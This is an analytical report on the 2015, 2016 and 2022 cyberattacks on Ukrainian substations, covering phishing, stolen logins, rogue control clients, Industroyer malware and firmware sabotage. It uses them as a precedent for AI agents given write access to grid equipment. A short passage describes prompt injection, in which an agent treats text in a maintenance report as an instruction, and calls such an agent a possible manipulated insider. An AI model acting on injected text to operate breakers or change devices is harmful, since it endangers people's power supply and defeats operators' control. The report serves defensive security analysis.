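# Cyberattacks on Ukrainian substations as a precedent for securing AI agents with write access to control systems

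## What are substation intelligent devices, and what does write access to them allow?

An electrical substation is a site on a power grid where lines meet, transformers raise or lower the voltage, and switches connect and disconnect equipment. Transmission substations connect high-voltage lines, while distribution substations lower the voltage for the feeders that supply towns and neighborhoods. *ICS Cross Industry Learning*, from the US security training institute SANS, groups the major equipment by function: switching power on and off, changing the voltage, and protecting, monitoring and controlling the switches and transformers.

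Intelligent electronic devices (IEDs) now do much of the protecting and controlling in a substation. An IED is an embedded computer that measures, protects or switches power equipment. "Intelligent" means only that it contains a processor. The best-known IED is the protective relay, which automatically disconnects equipment when it detects a fault, such as one caused by a tree falling across a line.

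Intelligent electronic devices (IEDs) are part of operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Attackers in OT want write access, which is permission to make changes such as opening a breaker or replacing a device's firmware. Attackers sought it in Ukraine between 2015 and 2022, and used it more than once to cut off power. A utility grants the same kind of access if it lets an AI system operate equipment.

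### One command, from the screen to the breaker

Suppose an operator in a control room wants to disconnect a line so that a repair crew can work on it. The line ends in an unstaffed substation some distance away, at a circuit breaker, which is a switch that can interrupt the current in a live line. The operator's screen, called a human-machine interface (HMI), shows a diagram of the grid with the state of every breaker. The operator selects the breaker, chooses "open" and confirms.

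The screen passes the request to the control server, the software a control room uses to monitor and operate many substations. Engineers usually call it SCADA, for supervisory control and data acquisition. MITRE's *Control Server* (2023), an entry in a US non-profit's catalog of industrial equipment and the attacks on it, describes a SCADA server as one that "heavily depends on the human operator to initiate control actions." The server does not enforce this assumption about how people use it. The request arrives from a logged-in session and carries no evidence that a person chose the action.

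The command travels from the control server over a long-distance link to the remote terminal unit (RTU), the substation computer that relays measurements to the control room and commands from it. MITRE's *Remote Terminal Unit (RTU)* (2023) counts both dedicated devices and software running on a ruggedized computer as RTUs.

Older substations may also have a serial-to-Ethernet converter between the control room and the devices. Many older devices have only a serial port, which sends bits one after another down a wire, and the converter passes messages between that wire and a modern network. It makes no decisions about the grid, but every command to the devices behind it passes through it, and when it fails, the control room can no longer monitor or command them. It also makes those devices reachable over a network, although their designers assumed a private wire.

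The RTU sends the command to the IED that controls the breaker. The IED runs small programs, one of which acts as the control switch for the physical breaker, according to *A Tale of Two Industroyers* (Salazar, Castro and colleagues, 2024). When the IED signals the breaker to open, the contacts separate and the current stops. The breaker's new position is then reported back up the same chain. In one example from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the control server requests data from its field devices every 5 or 60 seconds, and alarms can take priority over these routine requests.

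Real installations depart from this chain. NIST's 2023 guide to OT security notes that a control server may poll and command an IED directly, with no RTU between them. A protective relay is programmed to open the breaker without any command when its measurements indicate a fault, because a fault can wreck equipment long before an operator could react. Some of the most consequential actions in a substation therefore happen without an operator's involvement, based on settings that an engineer loaded earlier.

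Engineers load those numbers by a separate route, using engineering software, the vendor tools for setting up, programming or updating devices rather than operating them day to day. This software runs on an engineering workstation, which may be in the control center or in the substation. NIST adds that field sites often have their own remote connection, by dial-up modem or wide-area network, so that staff can diagnose and repair equipment without driving out. An IED can therefore have two access routes, one for operating it and one for engineering it. The two can overlap, since the definition of an operator screen in MITRE's catalog includes adjusting device parameters.

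An access path is the whole chain of connections, accounts and programs that leads from an outsider to a device that accepts commands. When the operator clicks, the command travels along the last part of such a path.

### What the protocols carry, and why old devices obey

The messages on these links follow protocols, which are published rules for how two devices format and exchange data. IEC 101 and IEC 104 carry measurements and breaker positions from the substation to the control room, and commands back. IEC 101 runs over slow serial lines. IEC 104 runs over TCP/IP, the protocols of the internet, although Salazar and colleagues point out that utilities generally run it on private networks leased from telecom companies. IEC 61850 is a family of protocols for traffic inside the substation. MMS connects workstations to IEDs, GOOSE lets IEDs signal one another directly, and Sampled Values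 delivers current and voltage readings to IEDs. The standard also includes a language for describing the substation's layout, so a single file can list the devices and what each one controls.

The older versions of these protocols, which are still common, don't verify who sent a message. A device acts on any message that is well formed and addressed to it. The designers cared about reliability and assumed that all traffic on the network was legitimate. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports on guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued in February 2026, after interviews with operators in energy, water, transport and other sectors. According to that guidance, an intruder on an OT network that uses these legacy protocols can often impersonate a device, alter messages in transit or issue commands without being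 detected.

Secure versions have existed for more than two decades, according to a CISA statement quoted by MeriTalk. Operators gave CISA reasons for not using them, and some are good. Upgrading a component can cost as much as the component did. Certain protection messages under IEC 61850 must arrive within 3 milliseconds, and operators feared that an old processor could not add or check a cryptographic signature in that time. They also worried that a device might discard a critical safety message because a certificate had expired. A relay that ignores a genuine command is dangerous too, and most operators have more experience with equipment failures than with attacks.

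After the second Ukrainian blackout, Dale Peterson, founder of the control-system security consultancy Digital Bond, told the US defense technology outlet C4ISRNET that people in his field used to say "access equals control." Anyone who could reach an RTU could do everything an attacker could want using its documented functions, without needing to find a flaw. Peterson calls this "insecure by design," and in remarks the R Street Institute published, he says it is much worse than a design that merely lacks security.

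He used the past tense when speaking to C4ISRNET because more secure RTUs were then reaching the market. The past tense looks premature. Dale Peterson's *Will CISA Recommend Securing ICS* (2022) describes the controllers and protocols as still insecure by design, and CISA's interviews four years later suggest the same.

The phrase omits that an intruder who can command a device still needs to know what to command. Peterson himself said that attackers, once in, are limited only by their engineering and automation capability. They have to work out which of several hundred numbered points is the breaker that matters and what will happen to the grid when it opens, which can take a human attacker months of study.

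### Five grades of write access

"Control" also covers actions with very different consequences. Opening a breaker and rewriting the software inside a relay are both writes, but a utility would recover from the first within hours, while recovering from the second might take weeks. The power industry already grades permissions to some extent. MITRE's guidance, in a copy on Hugging Face, cites IEC 62351, which gives example roles for power-system staff, and IEEE 1686, which defines permissions for users of IEDs. Five grades, ordered by how deep into the device the change goes, are enough to judge what an intruder or an AI system could do.

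The shallowest use of write access is operating a breaker. The effect shows within seconds, both on the operator's screen and in the homes that lose power. The operator can undo it by sending the opposite command or, if that fails, by sending a crew to close the breaker by hand. The opposite command works only if the operator still has working control and the intruder has stopped. Salazar and colleagues note that malware can repeat a command faster than a person can respond to it. In Kyiv in December 2016, the power went out at 11:53 p.m. and, by C4ISRNET's account, was back by 1:05 a.m.

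Write access can also allow a user to change a setpoint, the target value that a controller tries to maintain, such as the voltage on the output side of a transformer. According to NIST, control loops run on cycles of milliseconds to minutes, so the voltage begins to move toward the new target soon after the change, though a small change may pass for ordinary variation. Re-entering the old value reverses the change if someone notices it before anything overheats. NIST's example of an accident in OT is an operator who types 100 instead of 10. The controller receives the same message whether the cause is a slip, an attack or a bad decision by software.

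Changing a relay's settings, by contrast, usually has no immediate effect. If someone raises the current at which a relay disconnects a feeder, the line keeps carrying its normal load and the screen looks the same. The effect appears at the next fault, which may be months away, when the relay trips late or not at all and a backup relay has to cut off a larger area. A threshold set below the ordinary load is noticed at once, because the breaker opens. An engineer with a trusted copy of the old file can restore the settings quickly. Detecting the change and testing the restored relay are harder, and the testing is slow specialist work.

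Control logic is the program that decides what a device does under which conditions. A common example is an interlock, a rule that blocks an unsafe command, such as closing a breaker onto a line that a crew has grounded for repairs. If a change removes an interlock, nobody sees the effect until someone sends a command it would have blocked. Other logic changes take effect on the program's next cycle. To undo a change, an engineer has to reload a known good version and test it again. Comparing programs takes more skill than comparing lists of thresholds, so reviewers are more likely to miss an unwanted change.

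Replacing a device's firmware is the deepest change that write access allows, because the device's settings, logic and communications all run on this built-in software. A relay may stop monitoring the line while it is in update mode, according to MITRE text hosted by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center. If the new firmware is faulty, the device may never restart. It then can't be repaired remotely, because the software that would have received the repair is gone, and someone has to drive out with a replacement, if the utility has one in stock. C4ISRNET, citing researchers at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, reports that in 2015 malicious firmware permanently disabled devices that relayed commands to Ukrainian substations. In 2016 the attackers only deactivated such devices, and restoration was easier.

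A breaker operation is the most visible write on this scale and the easiest to reverse. Wrong settings or logic can go months without causing a symptom. A safeguard that relies on an operator noticing something odd on the screen therefore gives fair protection against the two shallow grades, but very little against a quiet change to a relay.

The grades of write access also tend to match the two ways of reaching a device. Operators can control breakers and change setpoints from their screen, while changing settings, logic or firmware normally requires engineering software. A utility can therefore limit an account by giving it the operator program and withholding the engineering software. How well this works depends on the device. CISA's *Secure by Demand*, a buyer's guide for OT equipment, lists weak authentication and insecure default passwords among the common weaknesses of OT products.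 If a device accepts engineering changes from anyone who can reach it, the limit holds only as long as the account's user stays within the approved program.

### Levels, agents and tool calls

Engineers usually draw a control system as a stack of levels, following the Purdue model. *Reference Architecture for Electric Energy OT and Accompanying Profiles* (2024), by SEI ETF, a task force set up by the US Secretary of Energy, adapts the model to the grid. Level 0 is the physical interface, meaning the sensors and the wiring to the breakers. IEDs and protection are at level 1, the RTU and any local operator screen at level 2, and the control center with its control server at level 3. The company's business network is level 4 and the internet level 5. Buffer networks, each typically between two firewalls, separate the larger zones. They are meant to make a message from the internet pass several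 guarded boundaries before it reaches physical equipment.

The level numbers vary between versions, so naming the device is less likely to confuse readers who compare documents than naming the level. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from seven countries wrote together, puts RTUs at level 1 and SCADA at level 2, each one level lower than the task force does.

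The nine agencies also place AI on the stack. Models that predict events such as equipment failure typically work at levels 0 to 3, while language models typically sit at levels 4 and 5, possibly working on data exported from the OT network. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools. The model itself only produces text, but in an agent that text can include a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. For example, a call might name a command tool and give it a breaker's identifier and the word "open." Ordinary software around the model reads the request, runs the tool under some account, and returns the result to the model as text. The write access therefore belongs to the tool and the account. If the agent's only tool reads measurements, and the tool's account can do nothing else,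 no output from the model will open a breaker.

In a prompt injection, an agent treats data, such as a remark in a maintenance report, as an instruction.

If an AI agent replaces the operator, it sends the same breaker command through a tool call instead of a click. The control server, the RTU, the IED and the breaker work the same way as before, because none of them depends on a person having made the choice. The agent may also already have the information an intruder would need to gather, because a utility that wants useful work from it will supply the list of points and the operating manuals.

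NIST's glossary defines an insider as an entity inside the security perimeter that is authorized to use a system but uses it in a way that those who granted the authorization did not approve. The definition does not mention motive, and "entity" can include software, so an AI agent with write access could fit it. The public record from Ukraine describes outsiders who used connections, stolen logins and programs to reach and control equipment. Utilities have largely based their defenses on that kind of analysis. Does it also cover an insider program that was connected on purpose and can be manipulated into acting?

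## How did attackers reach Ukrainian substations in 2015?

On the afternoon of December 23, 2015, intruders opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies, and about 225,000 customers lost power. No earlier cyberattack is publicly known to have caused a blackout. The intruders used stolen logins, the companies' remote connections and the dispatchers' everyday control software.

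Ukraine's regional distribution companies, called oblenergos, include Prykarpattyaoblenergo and Chernivtsioblenergo in the west and Kyivoblenergo around the capital. Much of what the public knows about the attack comes from a US government team that traveled to Ukraine and interviewed staff. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* is the short public alert that followed in February 2016. ICS-CERT, the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems, wrote a fuller version for limited circulation that March, also titled *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016).

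### From an office inbox to the control network

The attackers began with phishing emails. Booz Allen Hamilton's reconstruction, *When the Lights Went Out* (2016), dates the earliest known phishing of the power company Prykarpattyaoblenergo to May 12, 2014. Ukraine's six state railway operators received similar emails the same day. Another round reached electricity companies in western Ukraine in late March 2015, with a spreadsheet that the senders had already tried on television broadcasters. The power companies were among the targets of a much wider campaign, and it isn't clear that anyone was planning a blackout when it started.

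*Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage* (Whitehead et al., 2017), written by four engineers at Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, describes emails sent to office workers rather than control-room staff. The emails looked like official letters from the Energy Ministry, and the attached document asked the reader to enable macros, which are small programs embedded in a file. Enabling them installed BlackEnergy 3, a remote-access trojan, which gives an outsider a hidden connection to the computer.

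The employee gave the macro permission to run, and the macro feature worked as intended, so this step did not depend on a software flaw. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), written by three SANS instructors with the North American power industry's center for sharing threat information (E-ISAC), found no exploit code in the incident.

The intruders then collected logins. At Prykarpattyaoblenergo, according to Whitehead and colleagues, they compromised the server that held the company's user accounts and may have guessed passwords from it by brute force. At Kyivoblenergo they intercepted passwords by a method nobody has identified. ICS-CERT reported that in one case the intruders also created privileged accounts weeks before the outage. With working accounts, they had little further need for the malware. E-ISAC and SANS think the intruders probably moved away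 from the infected computers quickly to blend in with authorized users.

The attackers used those accounts to move from the business network to the control network. They logged in through the companies' virtual private networks (VPNs), encrypted connections that let staff reach the control network from elsewhere. The VPNs required only a username and password, a gap that US authorities later urged other utilities to close. Whitehead and colleagues add that a router separated the two networks, but its firewall rules were badly configured.

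The attackers still had to learn what to command, and each of the three companies ran a different distribution management system (DMS), a type of server that controls local grids. Oleksander Svetelyk, Ukraine's deputy energy minister, said the intruders had been gathering information for at least six months. Some of it was easy to find because equipment vendors had posted details of the RTU models and versions in use. E-ISAC and SANS rate this patient study of the networks as the attackers' strongest capability, above any of their tools. That fits Peterson's point that engineering knowledge limits what an intruder with access can do.

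### Moving cursors and a rogue client

At about 3:30 p.m., dispatchers at Chernivtsioblenergo saw their cursors start to move on their own, selecting breakers and opening them. Roughly half an hour later, the same thing happened at Prykarpattyaoblenergo, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), which the US Department of Energy funded.

The intruders had taken over the dispatchers' workstations with remote administration tools that the companies had installed. Security specialists would call these native tools, meaning legitimate software already on a system that an attacker can use instead of bringing malware. ICS-CERT reported that the takeover disabled the local keyboards and mice, so the dispatchers could watch but not intervene. Staff filmed one of the screens and gave the video to the US team.

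Kyivoblenergo's breakers began to open at about 3:35 p.m. Idaho National Laboratory concludes that the intruders there ran the DMS client on a remote computer, rather than taking over a dispatcher's screen. This program normally connects a dispatcher to the DMS server, and the intruders used it to send commands straight to the server over the VPN. Analysts call this a rogue client. The user was unauthorized, but the software was genuine and, in ICS-CERT's description, properly configured.

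Accounts differ on which method the attackers used at each company. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016), an investigation for the energy news service EnergyWire, reports that workers at all three companies watched cursors move. ICS-CERT confirms that the intruders used both methods but names no companies. Idaho National Laboratory does match methods to companies, but it cites one of its own training presentations, which is thin support. Its version is still the better guess, because the journalists were describing the attack in general and had no reason to separate the companies by method.

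A dispatcher who sees the cursor moving on its own knows that someone else is in control, and can at least phone a colleague or pull a cable. With a rogue client, the first visible sign may be that breakers have changed position, which can also happen in an ordinary fault. Removing the remote administration tools from every workstation would have blocked the takeover at two companies, but not the attack at Kyivoblenergo, where the DMS server accepted commands from a client with a valid login, as it normally does.

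Whitehead and colleagues report that at 4:10 p.m. operators at one company disabled the administrator account the intruders were using, but the intruders continued with a second one. The operators then shut down the whole control system, and after that the VPN. One company cut off remote access, but only in time to save a single substation. The attack lasted about an hour.

The attackers opened these breakers manually, over remote connections. The US team heard of several outside operators working at once, and Whitehead and colleagues found no evidence of automation. They noted that the cursors moved as if a person were holding the mouse, and that the attack ran across at least 17 local dispatch centers in a short time. Manual control limited the attackers' speed, and later attackers removed that limit by having software send the commands.

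### How much of the grid went dark

The US team put the three attacks within 30 minutes of each other, though accounts differ slightly on the exact times. Idaho National Laboratory reports that access began at 3:30, 3:35 and 4:06 p.m., while Whitehead and colleagues report that the attacks started at 3:30, 3:31 and about 4:00.

About 225,000 customers lost power, with more than 130 megawatts of load cut off. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine* gives a figure of more than 230,000 residents, which probably comes from the same count. E-ISAC and SANS call the effect on the national grid low because the outage affected a very small share of Ukraine's consumers for a few hours. Mild weather also helped. Sobczak and Behr note that temperatures that day reached the 50s Fahrenheit in much of the country, where December is usually below freezing.

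The counts of affected substations look contradictory at first, mostly because they cover different things:

| Source | Substations | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| E-ISAC and SANS | 30 | Kyivoblenergo alone: 7 at 110 kilovolts and 23 at 35 kilovolts |
| E-ISAC and SANS | at least 27 | described as all three companies |
| ICS-CERT | over 50 | all three companies |
| Idaho National Laboratory | at least 57 | all three companies |

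Of the four figures, only the total of 27 substations is inconsistent, because the total for three companies can't be smaller than the roughly 30 at Kyivoblenergo alone. E-ISAC and SANS themselves thought 27 was probably too low. It may be a count for the other two companies that somebody mislabeled as the total. This is a guess, but it would reconcile all four figures, since 30 and 27 add up to 57. The safest summary is about 30 substations at Kyivoblenergo and over 50 in all.

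These counts are a little hard to reconcile with the division between moving cursors and a rogue client. ICS-CERT reported that the attackers opened most of the breakers by taking over workstations, yet Kyivoblenergo, where they used the rogue client, accounts for about half of the substations. These can both be true, since some substations may have many more breakers than others. The attackers may also have used both methods at Kyivoblenergo.

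Kyivoblenergo first reported a three-hour outage, and power was back everywhere after about six hours. The companies restored it by sending engineers to the substations to close breakers by hand. ICS-CERT found that none of them had a plan for an attacker using their control systems against them, but their crews were used to running the grid manually and recovered quickly. ICS-CERT warned that US utilities, which rely more on automation, might find manual recovery harder.

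The lights came back long before remote control did. More than two months later, the companies were still operating breakers by hand.

### Sabotage of the recovery

The intruders had prepared to hinder the operators' response, in part before they opened any breakers. They began with the uninterruptible power supplies, which keep computers running on batteries when the mains fail. They used the units' remote management interface to schedule shutdowns. At Kyivoblenergo, they scheduled one for the servers, to take effect later that afternoon. At Prykarpattyaoblenergo, they switched off the battery supply to the internal telephone exchange. When its phones fail this way, a company loses contact with its regional offices and substations just when it needs to send crews out. Sobczak and Behr report that one critical control center also lost its backup power at 6 p.m., during the recovery.

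They also changed passwords on important systems, so legitimate users could not log back in.

The intruders did the most lasting damage to the serial-to-Ethernet converters that link the control room to older substation devices. Near the end of the attack, they loaded corrupted firmware onto the converters. At least 16 substations lost their connection to the control network this way, according to Idaho National Laboratory. E-ISAC and SANS call the tactic "blowing the bridges." Even if the operators recovered their workstations, their commands could no longer reach the substations.

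An opened breaker can be closed again, but these converters could not be repaired. Peterson explains that the bad firmware overwrote the converter's own function for receiving new firmware. ICS-CERT reported that even the manufacturer could not restore the devices. The company had to obtain, configure and install a new converter at each affected site. Until then, crews could supply customers with electricity, but someone had to drive to the substation each time to operate a breaker.

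How the intruders loaded the firmware is unknown. ICS-CERT noted that both affected device models let authorized users update firmware remotely, and suggested that the intruders may have logged in with stolen credentials. If so, they used a normal maintenance function to make the attack's deepest change, just as they had used a normal operating function to send the breaker commands.

Opinions differ on how much skill this took. According to E-ISAC and SANS, the attackers wrote custom firmware, probably before the attack, since they uploaded the same firmware to many sites within a short time. The SANS instructors are also highly confident that the attackers tested it first, because relying on luck would not fit the professionalism of the rest of the operation. Peterson, by contrast, writes that overwriting good firmware with garbage is easy, and that his own colleagues have ruined controller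 cards in the lab by accident. This suggests that a much less capable group could do the same damage once it had access, though the attackers may still have tested their firmware.

Lost converters explain only part of the months of manual operation, since most of the affected substations are not known to have lost any. According to Sobczak and Behr, the companies also could not trust their networks enough to go back to normal. Even if no device is broken, an operator who has watched a stranger use the control system needs some assurance that the stranger is gone, and checking every account and computer takes time.

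At all three companies, the intruders finished by running KillDisk, which erases selected files and corrupts the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts up. Many computers could no longer start. KillDisk hit machines used by management, personnel and finance staff as well as control-system staff. In at least one case it also destroyed an operator panel built into an RTU, which the manufacturer could not repair. The scheduled power cuts made the damage worse, because a wiped computer may keep running until something forces it to restart.

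Meanwhile, automated calls flooded the companies' phone lines. ICS-CERT knew of one affected call center, while Whitehead and colleagues name both Prykarpattyaoblenergo and Kyivoblenergo. The purpose of the calls is disputed. E-ISAC and SANS first thought they were meant to hide the extent of the outage from the operators, then decided they were more likely meant to frustrate customers. Kyivoblenergo later said the calls slowed its response. Its control screens were off, so it depended on customers to tell it where the power was out.

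The intruders opened breakers, which is the shallowest kind of write access, and replaced firmware, which is the deepest. They did almost no damage to the grid itself. Idaho National Laboratory's list of 21 techniques doesn't include changing a protective relay's settings, which could have damaged equipment at the next fault.

### How good the evidence is

The US team interviewed operations staff, IT staff and managers at six Ukrainian organizations: the three that lost power and three others that intruders had entered without disrupting operations. The team could not independently review the technical evidence, so it relied on accounts that agreed with each other and on documents that supported them.

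The evidence is weaker than a forensic investigation would provide, but the main events are not in doubt. The SANS instructors were skeptical at first, because utilities often blame malware for outages that have ordinary causes. They changed their minds after seeing malware samples and, through private channels, some of the technical data. They rated the credibility of the cyberattack claim 5 out of 5, their highest rating, and the amount of available technical information 4. Network traffic recordings from the attack and logs from the substation devices were missing, and KillDisk had deleted logs on some computers.

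The published accounts also draw on one another, so five reports that agree may rest on one set of interviews. Whitehead and colleagues drew on ICS-CERT, on E-ISAC and SANS, and on the Ukrainian government. Idaho National Laboratory drew on all of these and on Booz Allen Hamilton, which openly filled gaps by inferring the attackers' most likely method.

The connection between the phishing emails and the stolen logins is the weakest part of this account. All three companies reported BlackEnergy infections, and someone used valid logins to open the breakers, but nobody has established that BlackEnergy supplied those logins. BlackEnergy has a component that steals passwords, but Whitehead and colleagues report no sign that investigators found that component on the affected networks. CISA revised its alert in 2021 to attribute the attack to Russian state actors, but still describes the malware's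 role as unknown. ICS-CERT judged that BlackEnergy, if it played a part, was used in the preparation, and that any other remote-access trojan would have worked. E-ISAC and SANS go further, stating that neither BlackEnergy nor KillDisk contained what was needed to cause the outage.

Early press coverage misdirected defenders by blaming the blackout on the BlackEnergy malware. A utility could have searched its computers for BlackEnergy, found nothing, and still had a VPN that admitted anyone with a password.

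### Signs that someone could have noticed

Analysts at Idaho National Laboratory examined how much warning the power companies might have had. From public accounts of the attack, they listed 86 traces that the intruders' techniques would have left for staff to notice, such as an odd email or a login at a strange hour. Of these, 48 came from techniques used before the intruders began moving the operators' cursors, and the analysts judged 34 of those 48 more likely than the rest to catch someone's attention. Staff could have noticed them over a period of 575 days, starting with the phishing of May 2014.

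The figures somewhat overstate how much warning the companies had. The analysts worked from published reports and inferred many of the 34 traces, so these are not alerts that the companies received and ignored. Several are names of malicious files, which a defender could hardly have searched for before anyone had analyzed the campaign. Three more come from the commands that the rogue client sent at Kyivoblenergo, after the attack had begun. Some early signs were also hard to detect. When the May 2014 file appeared, only 16 of 52 antivirus products recognized it as malicious.

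Even with those removed, many signs of the attack remain, including documents that asked office staff to enable macros, computers that began to scan the network, and remote sessions from unfamiliar machines. The unauthorized accounts were probably the best chance to detect it. New accounts with high privileges are rare, and a company can check them against its own records without knowing anything about the attacker's tools. ICS-CERT concluded that monitoring for such accounts would have alerted administrators weeks before the blackout.

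Only one of the six organizations in the US interviews followed ICS-CERT's recommended practices for monitoring control networks, and it was not among the three that lost power. This is weak evidence that monitoring prevented an outage, because two of the organizations without such monitoring also had intruders and kept operating. No one has explained why the attackers didn't disrupt them.

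## How did software send the commands in 2016 and 2022?

In 2015, several attackers took about an hour to open breakers by hand. Just before midnight on December 17, 2016, a program automatically opened breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv. Attackers had a new version of the program ready in April 2022, and that October they used a utility's own control server to send the commands. Security researchers attribute all these attacks to Sandworm, a hacking group in Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU.

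The software automated only the last step, sending the commands. People still had to enter the networks, find machines that could reach a substation and work out which numbered points were breakers. That work took months in 2016 and at least several weeks before each of the 2022 attacks.

### The Kyiv blackout of December 2016

The target was Pivnichna, a substation owned by Ukrenergo, the national transmission company. UNIAN's *Serious power failure reported in Kyiv region over weekend, reasons named* repeats the loss figures that Ukrenergo posted on Facebook. Kyivenergo, the capital's supplier, lost 144.9 megawatts of load, and Kyivoblenergo, which had also lost power in 2015, lost 58 megawatts. A pumped-storage power plant lost the supply for its own equipment. A later UNIAN report adds that Ukrenergo put the loss at about one-fifth of Kyiv's consumption at that time of night.

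Ukrenergo's head, Vsevolod Kovalchuk, said staff switched the equipment to manual mode, began restoring supply 30 minutes later, and had power back for everyone within an hour and 15 minutes (Interfax-Ukraine, *Overnight loss of power in parts of Kyiv city, region*, 2016).

These are the company's own numbers from the days after the attack, and they are the best available. They add up to about 203 megawatts, compared with about 130 that the three distribution companies lost in 2015, though the 2015 outage lasted up to six hours. *CRASHOVERRIDE*, a 2017 report from the US industrial security firm Dragos, found that the attack affected a single transmission substation. A transmission substation feeds many distribution substations, so an attack on one could cut off more load than the attack on 50 or more substations the year before.

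### What Industroyer did

A Slovak antivirus company discovered the malware and named it Industroyer, while Dragos called it CrashOverride. It is the first known malware designed to attack a power grid. It has a launcher, four modules that each use a different industrial protocol, and a wiper, which deletes files to slow recovery.

The four protocols are IEC 101, IEC 104, IEC 61850 and OPC DA, a standard that lets programs exchange data with equipment from different manufacturers. Which module the attackers need depends on where they run the program. From a control-room computer they can command RTUs at many substations, and from a workstation inside a substation they can command the IEDs directly. Salazar and colleagues found that most of the modules first shut down the legitimate control program or take over its connection, so that it can't reverse their changes. They then send commands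 to open or close the breakers.

The breaker commands didn't depend on a flaw in the RTU or the IED, so Dragos warned that utilities could not fix the problem by patching.

A timer starts the attack, so the attackers need no live connection when the breakers open. Cutting off remote access, which saved one substation in 2015, would not have stopped a program already inside the network and set to start later. Salazar and colleagues point out that such a program could in principle work even on a network with no outside connection, if someone carried it in.

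The surviving evidence doesn't show exactly what happened at Pivnichna. Nobody has published the configuration files that specified which breakers the program should address, so Salazar and colleagues could not determine what it targeted or which commands it sent there. The timers also don't quite match the time of the outage. One recovered launcher had a start time of 22:27 UTC, which is 12:27 a.m. in Kyiv, about half an hour after the power went out. Another was set for December 20. The copies analysts have may therefore not be the ones that opened the first breakers.

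### How the attackers got there

In *Anatomy of an Attack* (2018), Joe Slowik, then a researcher at Dragos, reconstructed the intrusion from logs and forensic data that earlier analysts did not have. He thinks it may have started with phishing as early as January 2016, weeks after the first blackout. The attackers were established in the office network by October at the latest.

How the attackers crossed into the control network is less certain. Slowik thinks they most likely collected logins from office computers and reused them, either to log in remotely or to use existing VPN connections. The first control-network machine they reached, in early December, was either connected to both networks or at least reachable from the office side. Idaho National Laboratory writes that it was connected to both, but the logs aren't enough to confirm this.

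On December 1 the attackers created two accounts on this machine, gave them privileges and switched off the event log, all within about a minute. That is too fast for someone typing, so they were probably running a script. Intruders had also created privileged accounts weeks before the 2015 outage.

On December 12 the attackers moved to a set of database servers. In a control network, such servers often store past measurements, so they connect to many other machines. From there the attackers tried one administrator password on more than 100 machines. They addressed these machines by name, so they must have already had a fairly good map of the network. They copied Industroyer to its final positions on December 16 and 17.

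The attackers did nearly all of this with native tools: the database's own functions, ordinary system commands and a common administrator's utility. Before the final payload, the only malware Slowik found in use was a publicly available program for stealing passwords. The attackers had also left a custom backdoor on some computers, which early reports gave a lot of attention. There is no sign in the logs that they used it to deliver or start Industroyer, and Slowik concludes that they didn't need it. The logs had gaps, so the backdoor may have played some part that wasn't recorded.

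Analysts had called Industroyer a major advance, and its grid engineering was one, but the attackers reached the substation by much more ordinary means. Slowik writes that even a junior penetration tester, someone hired to test networks by breaking into them, would recognize the techniques.

### The attempt on the protective relays

The attackers also used a separate tool to try to disable protective relays at the substation. This tool did rely on a flaw, an already public one in Siemens relays. Idaho National Laboratory counts four relays as targets. The tool was meant to make a relay stop responding, but it failed because of mistakes in its code, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage*.

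The purpose of the attempt to disable the relays is an inference, which Slowik set out in a 2019 paper for Dragos. Early analysts had noticed the relay tool without fully understanding it, according to Information Professionals Association's *New clues show how Russia's grid hackers aimed for physical destruction*. Slowik based his argument on the order of events. The attackers first opened the breakers, then wiped control computers so that operators lost their view of the substation, and planned to disable the relays last.

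A relay has nothing to protect while its line is dead, but it is needed again when someone closes the breaker and current returns. Ukrainian crews had restored power by hand in 2015, and an attacker could expect them to do so again with their screens blank. If the relays were not working, an overcurrent during restoration might damage the transmission equipment, and the utility would have to repair or replace it. On this reading, the attackers caused the blackout so that the operators' quick recovery would damage the equipment. The Dragos summary of the paper calls this the "most-likely intention" behind the relay attempt.

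The argument that the attackers wanted to make restoring power unsafe is plausible, mainly because turning off a relay adds little to an outage that has already happened. Idaho National Laboratory also considers this likely, but it worked from public reports, so its agreement isn't independent confirmation. A simpler possibility is that the attackers may have seen the relays as one more thing to break, since they had ruined converters in 2015 just to slow recovery. No published document or confession shows which explanation is right.

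Slowik wrote, in a paper quoted by SecurityWeek, that the effect would have been unclear even if everything had worked, because transmission systems have many other safeguards. He thought the outage might have lasted months or longer if equipment had been damaged. Two years earlier, Dragos had estimated that Industroyer could cause outages of hours or possibly a few days, but not weeks. The two estimates are compatible because the longer one assumes physical damage.

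If the tool had worked, it would have had much the same effect as quietly changing a relay's settings, but the attackers would not have needed write access to those settings.

### A second version in April 2022

On April 8, 2022, six weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, defenders at a regional Ukrainian energy company found a successor to Industroyer on their network. ESET, the Slovak company that had discovered Industroyer, helped Ukraine's government computer emergency team, CERT-UA, respond to the attack, and analyzed the new malware in *Industroyer2* (2022).

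According to Idaho National Laboratory, the attackers had been in the company's office network since at least February 17, about seven weeks before the attack. Nobody has established how they got in or how they moved from there to the control network. They built the program on March 23. On April 8, one of them scheduled it about an hour ahead, to run at 7:10 p.m. Ukrainian time. (Idaho National Laboratory gives 5:10 p.m., but ESET recorded the time in UTC, and the laboratory seems to have converted it wrongly.) Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, said the attackers chose a time when people would be home from work and watching the news (*Ukraine says it thwarted 'serious' Russian hack against its power grid*, The Times of Israel).

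Industroyer2 is narrower than the original. It uses only IEC 104, and its list of targets is built into the program, so the attackers would have to rebuild it to attack a different utility. ESET doubts that this bothered them, since they had used each version only once in five years. Salazar and colleagues guess that the attackers were in a hurry because of the war.

The attackers also spread programs that wipe Windows, Linux and Solaris computers. ESET believes they already had logins for these machines and wiped them to keep operators from regaining control. The first wipers were due to start more than an hour before the breaker commands. That may have been a mistake, because staff are likely to notice when their computers stop working. Idaho National Laboratory thinks the company realized it was under attack just before the commands were due, though no source explains how.

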